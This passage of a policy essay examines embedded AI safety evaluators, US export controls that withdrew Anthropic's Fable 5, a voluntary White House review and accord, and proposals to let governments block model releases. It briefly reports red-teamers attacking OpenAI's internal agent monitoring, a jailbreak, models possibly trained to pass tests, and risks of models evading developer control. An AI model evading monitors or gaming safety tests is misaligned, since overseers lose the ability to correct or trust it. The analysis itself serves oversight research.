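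Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

The other terms limit what assessors can learn and what they can say. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may study at least one internal-only model, at the stage when outsiders know least about it, but may not publish any results about it. However, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit receives the unredacted report.

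Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo might be able to establish this from logs. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the arrangement.

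Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the limits defeat much of the purpose. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which gives an employee who wants to report a problem quietly good reason not to.

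Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The company later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to walk it back quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce plans a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

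OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is normal security practice for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but if assessors find that a model is unsafe to release, the delay could keep that finding unpublished until after the launch.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cites banking supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The comparison fits METR's access at Anthropic fairly well, but banking supervisors work for a public agency.

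| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at a large US national bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models and selected records for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more | A legal right to examine the bank's records |
| Right to publish | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions and results on internal-only models stay private | Very little, because the law keeps most findings confidential |
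| Funding | No payment for risk assessments; developers supply access and computing credits | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Compulsory fees that banks pay to the examiners' agency |
| Power to stop anything | None | None, but it can go directly to a committee that can halt a release | The agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice |

Bank examiners can work in private because their agency can give banks orders. Evaluators embedded in an AI company lack that authority, so they depend on being able to publish their findings. If they can't publish, they can do little more than try to persuade the company.

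The power to give orders isn't enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors were slow to recognize the bank's weaknesses and did too little to make it fix the ones they found.

Funding looks like the healthiest part of the new arrangements. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore does not need a developer's goodwill to fund its work. Operational independence is harder, since METR's team works on Anthropic's hardware, in Anthropic's offices, with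 access that Anthropic chose to give. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds in EconoTimes that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

### How evaluators can change a decision without a veto

The simplest way for outside evaluators to influence a deployment decision is to tell the people making it something they did not know. OpenAI says that outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March, also with new findings. A company has good reason to fix such problems, because its managers do not want unmonitored agents either. Evaluators have much less influence when managers already know about a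 risk and have accepted it.

Public disagreement puts more pressure on companies. One criticism METR (2026) made of Anthropic's February report on automated research was that it included a survey about the use of the company's models whose small sample, coarse questions and framing made it, METR thought, poor evidence about risk. METR's November review may also have influenced Anthropic's announcement five days later that it had met its threshold for such research, though the timing does not prove it.

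Evaluators can also inform people outside the company who have power over it. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR, METR's November assessment of Anthropic prompted calls for new rules on AI that speeds up its own development. Passing a law takes far longer than launching a model, so this mostly affects later deployment decisions.

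Transluce's direct access to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may prove to be the most useful route. The committee can halt a release but has no publicly known dedicated staff. If Transluce's technical staff found that OpenAI's tests missed serious deception, they could send the committee the full evidence without going through the managers who wanted to launch. Transluce cannot halt a release itself, so the committee would still have to act, and a six-week pilot covering part of the company's testing cannot replace permanent analysts.

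Timing limits all of these routes. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered models in use almost four months earlier, and Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, four days after the review appeared. Continuous access should let evaluators raise concerns much sooner, but it is too early to tell whether it will, because METR's team started in October and Transluce's pilot only in early December.

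### Whether a veto would compromise independence

An evaluator with a veto could stop a dangerous release even if managers found the evidence unconvincing or inconvenient. It would also share responsibility for every release it allowed. If one of those models later caused harm, the evaluator would have a reason to defend its earlier judgement at a time when the public needed it to investigate freely. Employees might also become less candid, because an engineer who would discuss an ambiguous test with an outside researcher may not discuss it with someone who could cancel the project over it.

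The company's choice of evaluator would matter much more as well. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of getting past any one evaluator. If the developer may approach three and needs approval from only one, and their errors are independent, the chance that the model gets through is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A developer that was free to keep asking evaluators could get the answer it wanted without bribing anyone, because evaluators that wanted more work would soon learn which answer developers preferred. More companies may soon be choosing evaluators, since six developers have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31.

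The example of bank examiners suggests that an evaluator can hold a veto and remain independent. Their agency can give banks orders, but banks cannot replace an examiner with a more lenient one. An evaluator appointed by a public body, with a guaranteed term and a legal right to information, could hold a veto and still be more independent than one that relies on a developer's goodwill. METR and OpenAI's assessors lack these safeguards, so giving them a veto now would put them under more pressure with little to protect them from it.

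Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers may have unintentionally trained their models to do well on the available tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants the evidence about risk to be public so that researchers can develop proper standards. A veto based on secret evidence and no agreed method would depend on a few people's judgement, and however well those people were chosen, outsiders could not tell whether they had judged well.

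This objection is weaker against a temporary hold. An evaluator could have the power to pause a deployment for two weeks while a board committee or public official reads the full evidence and decides. A mistaken hold would cause only a short delay, and the evaluator would not have to settle what level of risk is acceptable. For internal use, the hold would work only if the company told the evaluator before giving a model new powers, such as permission to run experiments unattended. Otherwise six people would have to notice the change themselves in a company with thousands of employees and far more AI agents.

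## Powers governments have used over releases

Governments may be able to order a developer to delay a release, which an outside evaluator can only advise. Government powers over releases take two main forms. A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish or report what it knows about the danger but leaves the decision in its hands. A power to approve or block lets an official overrule the developer. Most laws written for frontier AI create duties to disclose. When the US government forced two models off the market in June 2026, it had to rely on export law.

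### Disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because each developer writes its own framework and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the state can penalise it for violating the framework but not for making the framework lenient.

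New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have judged the risk first, but a court could later have ruled that they were wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul got the prohibition removed in negotiations before signing the act in December 2025, and the final text resembles SB 53. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

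The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most leading American developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance, although Meta refused. Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, goes ahead only if it judges the model to be within that limit, and sends its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office.

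The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission therefore has real power over deployment, but developers do not need its approval before putting a model on sale.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
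| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who judges the remaining risk | The developer | The developer | The developer first, but the Commission can disagree |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

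A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the American fines would hardly affect when it launches. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. Bad publicity, which disclosure laws help produce, may deter American developers more than the penalties do.

The federal government has opposed many state AI laws. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that a December 2025 order lets the US attorney general sue states over AI rules the attorney general considers unconstitutional. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states have kept legislating despite attempts in Congress to override them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

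### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. The order gives national security as its reason and cites the president's general authority under the Constitution and the law, without naming a particular statute.

It sets up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", whom officials help choose. A public launch might come later still. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a pathogen could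 fall outside the review.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. This gives developers only limited protection. Agencies cannot cite that section as a basis for licensing, but a later clause preserves any powers they have under other laws. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge its model's designation.

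Six days after the signing, J. Benton Heath wrote in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. A normal federal rule would have gone through public comment, and opponents could have challenged it in court.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality.

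The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Schneider reports in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also seems to have played a part. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it in AI, so it would help to know what Jassy told officials.

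Anthropic said the jailbreak was essentially a request for Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if every frontier developer had to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop.

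The argument against the suspension is strong if Anthropic had seen all the government's evidence, but the company had received only a verbal account and could not be sure it was complete. An export lawyer in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, reasoning that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is sensible when a mistaken suspension is short and does little harm, but this one cut off a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use.

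The legal basis was weaker. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department privately tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that this regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter covered all foreign nationals and did not identify any such use.

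It is also unclear whether using a hosted model is an export. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code, and in 2016 the department itself explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. The department's best reply is probably that foreign developers can use a model's answers to copy some of its abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay casts doubt on whether this is enough, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

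The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg published the text on June 16, four days after Anthropic complied. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In July, the head of the bureau that runs export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

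Anthropic could have sued, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Anthropic's main remaining arguments would have been that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but the controls ended a week later, long before a court would normally decide such a case.

Commerce first authorised access for specific trusted partners. It then lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The short suspension suggests that officials acted in good faith and were willing to change their minds, but other developers could not tell from it what kind of jailbreak would get their own models withdrawn. *America Is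 Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) calls the episode "vibe policymaking", with no clear standard or predictable process.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

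The government issued no public order to back its request, so OpenAI had nothing to appeal. It could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. If, hypothetically, a limited launch would cost a company $600 million and a forced withdrawal $3 billion, the company would expect to save money by agreeing to the limits whenever it thought refusal carried more than a 20% chance of withdrawal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government had real authority over the launch but no formal authority.

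OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating, while according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), federal officials vetted them. The two accounts may describe the same process, but OpenAI would still choose its partners if it only shared a list of names, whereas vetting would take that choice away from it.

In early August, the administration finished the review framework called for in the June order and decided not to publish it. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited access for the developer's own employees and detailed logs of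 who used it. That would restrict internal deployment, which neither California's law nor New York's does. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, and by then staff may already have used them for weeks.

The framework excludes open models, which a developer cannot recall after release, so officials would review only models that a developer can switch off. The administration may have wanted to protect open-source research, or doubted that it could enforce anything after release, though that doubt would be a reason to review open models earlier rather than not at all.

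Secrecy also weakens the framework as a safety measure. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it. Axios reported in September that even the invited companies were essentially working from memory. The framework had no process for telling the public about incidents involving unreleased models, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Also in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, partly because Congress was considering its own rules.

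Classifying the benchmark is easier to defend, because a public test of hacking skills could help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to train their models to evade it. Those risks do not explain why the government also kept the definitions, deadlines and procedures secret.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each promised controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough power to oversee those controls, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress. The accord followed the summer's incidents and developers' calls to slow down.

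Duball reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced a schedule. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract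 with an auditor, then release several models before the first audit is complete.

Some of these commitments require little new work from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety teams and outside evaluators and publish plans for safeguards. The accord probably matters more at companies such as Nvidia, which had taken less part in this kind of oversight. But each company still decides whether to release its systems, and would mainly lose its reputation and the administration's goodwill if it broke its commitments.

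### A licensing system in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now operates a licensing system in all but name. He makes this argument most fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the unpublished framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

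Conner accepts that no single government action created the system. A licensing authority sets standards and decides who may have early access and when a product can go on general sale. Between June and August, the administration did or claimed a version of each, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 gave developers good reason to agree to its requests. The table shows that little formal law was involved.

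| Action | Legal basis | Stated reason | What the public could read | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2: order on early access | President's general authority | National security, mainly cyber risks | The order, but not the benchmark or later framework | None under the order |
| June 12: withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | National security, without details | The letter, once Bloomberg had obtained it | Courts, on narrow grounds |
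| June 26: limited release of GPT-5.6 | None given | A government request | OpenAI's announcement | No order to appeal |
| June 30: controls lifted, with Fable 5 back on July 1 | Export controls | Completed review | The outcome, but no general standard | No clear route for anyone who objected |
| September 29: accord | Voluntary promises | Safer development | The accord, and deadlines in December | No order to appeal |

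Conner mainly worries that officials could abuse their power by secretly approving one company's model and holding back a competitor's, or by treating one political party as a "trusted partner" and giving it a powerful model before an election. Conner does not report that either has happened. An ordinary licensing law would make such abuse harder to hide, because it would normally require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Developers currently have some of the burdens of a licence without these protections.

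Critics of regulation reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the June order, and treated the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Conner's description of what happened is more credible because people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs support it.

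Defenders of the June order can say that its review is voluntary. Kristian Stout praises the order in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics) for treating AI as a security issue without requiring "a federal permission slip" for every model. He also warned that the review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies. Another defence is that the government acted on a serious danger and ended its restrictions within weeks. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

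A Just Security article, by contrast, argues that the order's testing is worthwhile but should be mandatory, because a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". This is compatible with Conner's view, because large American companies with hosted models, foreign customers and government contracts have much more to lose by refusing an official request than a developer that publishes its weights or has little business with the government. The present arrangement therefore puts the most pressure on developers that were already cooperating.

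This may still be too irregular to call a licensing system. A licensing authority would normally decide every application, but the public evidence of officials controlling a launch consists mainly of two cases within a month. Developers instead face a chance that officials will intervene, which is less predictable. Conner and Anthropic both want Congress to replace this arrangement with a statutory power to block releases, subject to clear procedures.

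### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

In the export-control case, the government wanted to allow less access to a model than its developer did, but it had wanted more in an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

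The surveillance limit restricts more than existing law does. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the policy analyst Dean Ball explained that the government generally needs a warrant to wiretap someone but can often acquire data about people in other ways. AI could make it much easier to search that data for details of individual lives, so a promise to use a model only lawfully would still allow a lot that many people would call surveillance.

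The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage or spying. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) dates the designation to only weeks before March 20. According to Conner, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The designation made refusal much more damaging, though it did not force Anthropic to supply a model without limits. Other developers could also see that a competitor could quickly replace them.

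The government had issued parallel designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

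The government is reasonably concerned that a company might change a model or cut off access while the military is relying on it in combat. Voters can remove the officials who command the military, but not Anthropic's executives. However, the department could have addressed that concern by buying from another company. The designation went further by labeling Anthropic a danger to other people's supply chains, which is why the question of retaliation mattered.

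Anthropic obtained court rulings on the designations, but never on the export controls. The rulings took months, and while the cases continued, the company either remained subject to the designations or relied on temporary relief.

The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for safety. If the government treats a developer's ability to change or withdraw a deployed model as a security risk, a developer that wants military contracts has a reason to give up that ability, which would make its deployments harder to reverse.

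## Whether the law should let a government block a release

In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to stretch an export law that Congress had not written for AI models to take Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and several members of Congress want laws written for AI, and some of their proposals would let the government block a release openly and on stated grounds. They disagree about how serious the danger must be and who has to prove it.

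### What each proposal would authorise

The oldest proposal is a licensing system, under which a company cannot go ahead until it has convinced a government agency to let it. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to do this. Congress passed neither proposal, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

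Anthropic (2026) proposed a narrower power in June, in its Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the company's risk report. A government agency could then step in if it found any of these violations:

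- The company had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company or the evaluator had found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The ground about time and access could matter most. If a law like this had applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and Britain's AI Security Institute had been the required evaluator, the fact that the institute had only three working days with the model might have been enough to justify a ban.

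Anthropic presents all this as a set of options for legislators, who could also choose to limit the agency's power. One limit would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. Another would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after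 finishing an assessment to report such a risk. A judge in Washington, DC would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The bill would also override some state AI laws.

The bill does not fully match Anthropic's June framework, although a company spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. The framework's threshold is a "significant" risk, and imminence matters only for emergency orders. Under the draft as Politico described it, the government could not block a release solely because the company had skipped all its tests.

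The bill's main weakness is the word "imminent", which limits the government far more than the threshold of 50 casualties does. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of helping someone kill a million people in the next three years. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths, but a judge could easily decide that nothing is imminent. A cyberattack that would almost certainly injure 60 people next week would qualify. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the bill would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts, but any law with a threshold has to set it somewhere, and 50 casualties is low.

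Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He adds that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That could be true if the new test replaced the broad export powers that officials used in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said within days of the leak that it would revise the draft.

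Six weeks later, Dario Amodei asked for considerably more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, sets out what the five principles in Amodei's November essay would allow:

- Developers would have to assess a frontier model when its training or internal use begins, without waiting for a release.
- Public agencies, or third parties they license, would test models, and the government could block an internal training run as well as a launch.
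- Evaluators inside the companies would check whether safety practices work as described.
- A significantly more capable model could not help improve its successor until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- A qualified agency would stop the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train", and it returns the debate close to where it stood in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei had already compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. He warned that the strongest systems might soon look more like nuclear materials and need tougher rules.

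In two principles published the same day, OpenAI called for limits on AI's capability relative to people that would change over time, and for proof of safeguards before each increase in capability, but it did not say who would enforce them. The education researcher Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Constantin quotes Altman and Greg Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

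That is a little harsh, because OpenAI has asked for public oversight elsewhere. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to strengthen public institutions so that they could evaluate models before deployment, and promised concrete proposals on pacing soon. But an institution that can evaluate a model can't necessarily block its release. The evaluator in OpenAI's June plan could not stop a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

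| | Licensing (2023) | Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Amodei's principles (November 2026) | OpenAI's principles (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Development above a set scale | Poor or missing evaluations, or a finding of significant risk | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Failed tests, or capability that outruns safety | Reaching an agreed capability threshold |
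| Who must prove the case | Developer | Agency must show a violation | Government must show the risk | Developer, it seems, at capability thresholds | Developer |
| Who decides | New agency | Agency, or a court at its request | Judge in Washington | Qualified agency | Nobody named |
| Deadline | None proposed | None for ordinary reviews; emergency orders could lapse without a court's support | 72 hours for evaluators to report | 60 to 90 days before a model may help improve the next | None |
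| Appeal | Left open | Fast court review | A court decides from the start | Defined administrative process, details open | None |
| Internal use | Included, since the licence covers development | In risk reports; blocking mainly concerns deployment | Unclear, though the bill mentions "use" | Included, as is training | Included in principle |

### The argument for a power to block

One argument for letting a government block a release is that the system could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Another is that a company loses business if it holds back alone, and only a law can bind every developer at once.

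Anthropic's own conduct supports the point about competition. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps improve the next, but his company has adopted a wait of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents the gap as an example of the pressure that investors and rivals put on companies that try to be careful. Congress could remove two problems with a private pact: one refusal could undo it, and competitors who agree to delay products may break antitrust law.

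Karpf reaches a similar conclusion from a much less friendly starting point. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he calls the present arrangement, in which a few unencumbered companies compete for customers and investors, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He sees this as a reason to stop relying on the industry to police itself, whichever company proposes the rules.

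These points show that some binding rule is necessary, but that rule could be a fine. The argument for letting a government block a release is that the damage can exceed what the company is able to pay, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. For dangers that are smaller or easier to reverse, fines and lawsuits may be enough.

### Whether officials would know enough

Amodei raises this objection to his own view. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks both were good reasons to ask only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, but that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since made the danger concrete enough to regulate.

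The dangers are clearer now, but the institutions to measure them barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's plan found that most of what the plan needs, including definitions of thresholds and bodies to assess models, "has yet to be built", and that policymakers are responsible for building much of it. Anthropic's plan depends on the same work.

Anthropic would ask less of officials. If the agency may act only on listed violations, its staff must be able to tell whether an evaluation was thorough, which is easier than running one. Evaluators would supply the technical judgement. Companies might choose lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, at least in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random.

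Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group is getting useful help from a model that passed its evaluation. An agency with no right to use its own assessment could do nothing until an evaluator changed its mind. Regulators can also depend too heavily on other people's checks, as the Boeing case shows. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agency issue a short-term emergency order on its own evidence and then require it to persuade a court.

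### Whether officials would abuse the power

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it hard to dismiss the worry that officials might block a model to punish its maker. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and would let a developer challenge any remedy through a fast court review. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to avoid what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions.

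The best reply is that officials can already block releases. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June required no new statute, so refusing to pass one does not protect developers from retaliation. A statute protects them only if it leaves the government no other way to block a model over catastrophic risk. Otherwise, an official who cannot meet the statute's standards can go back to export law.

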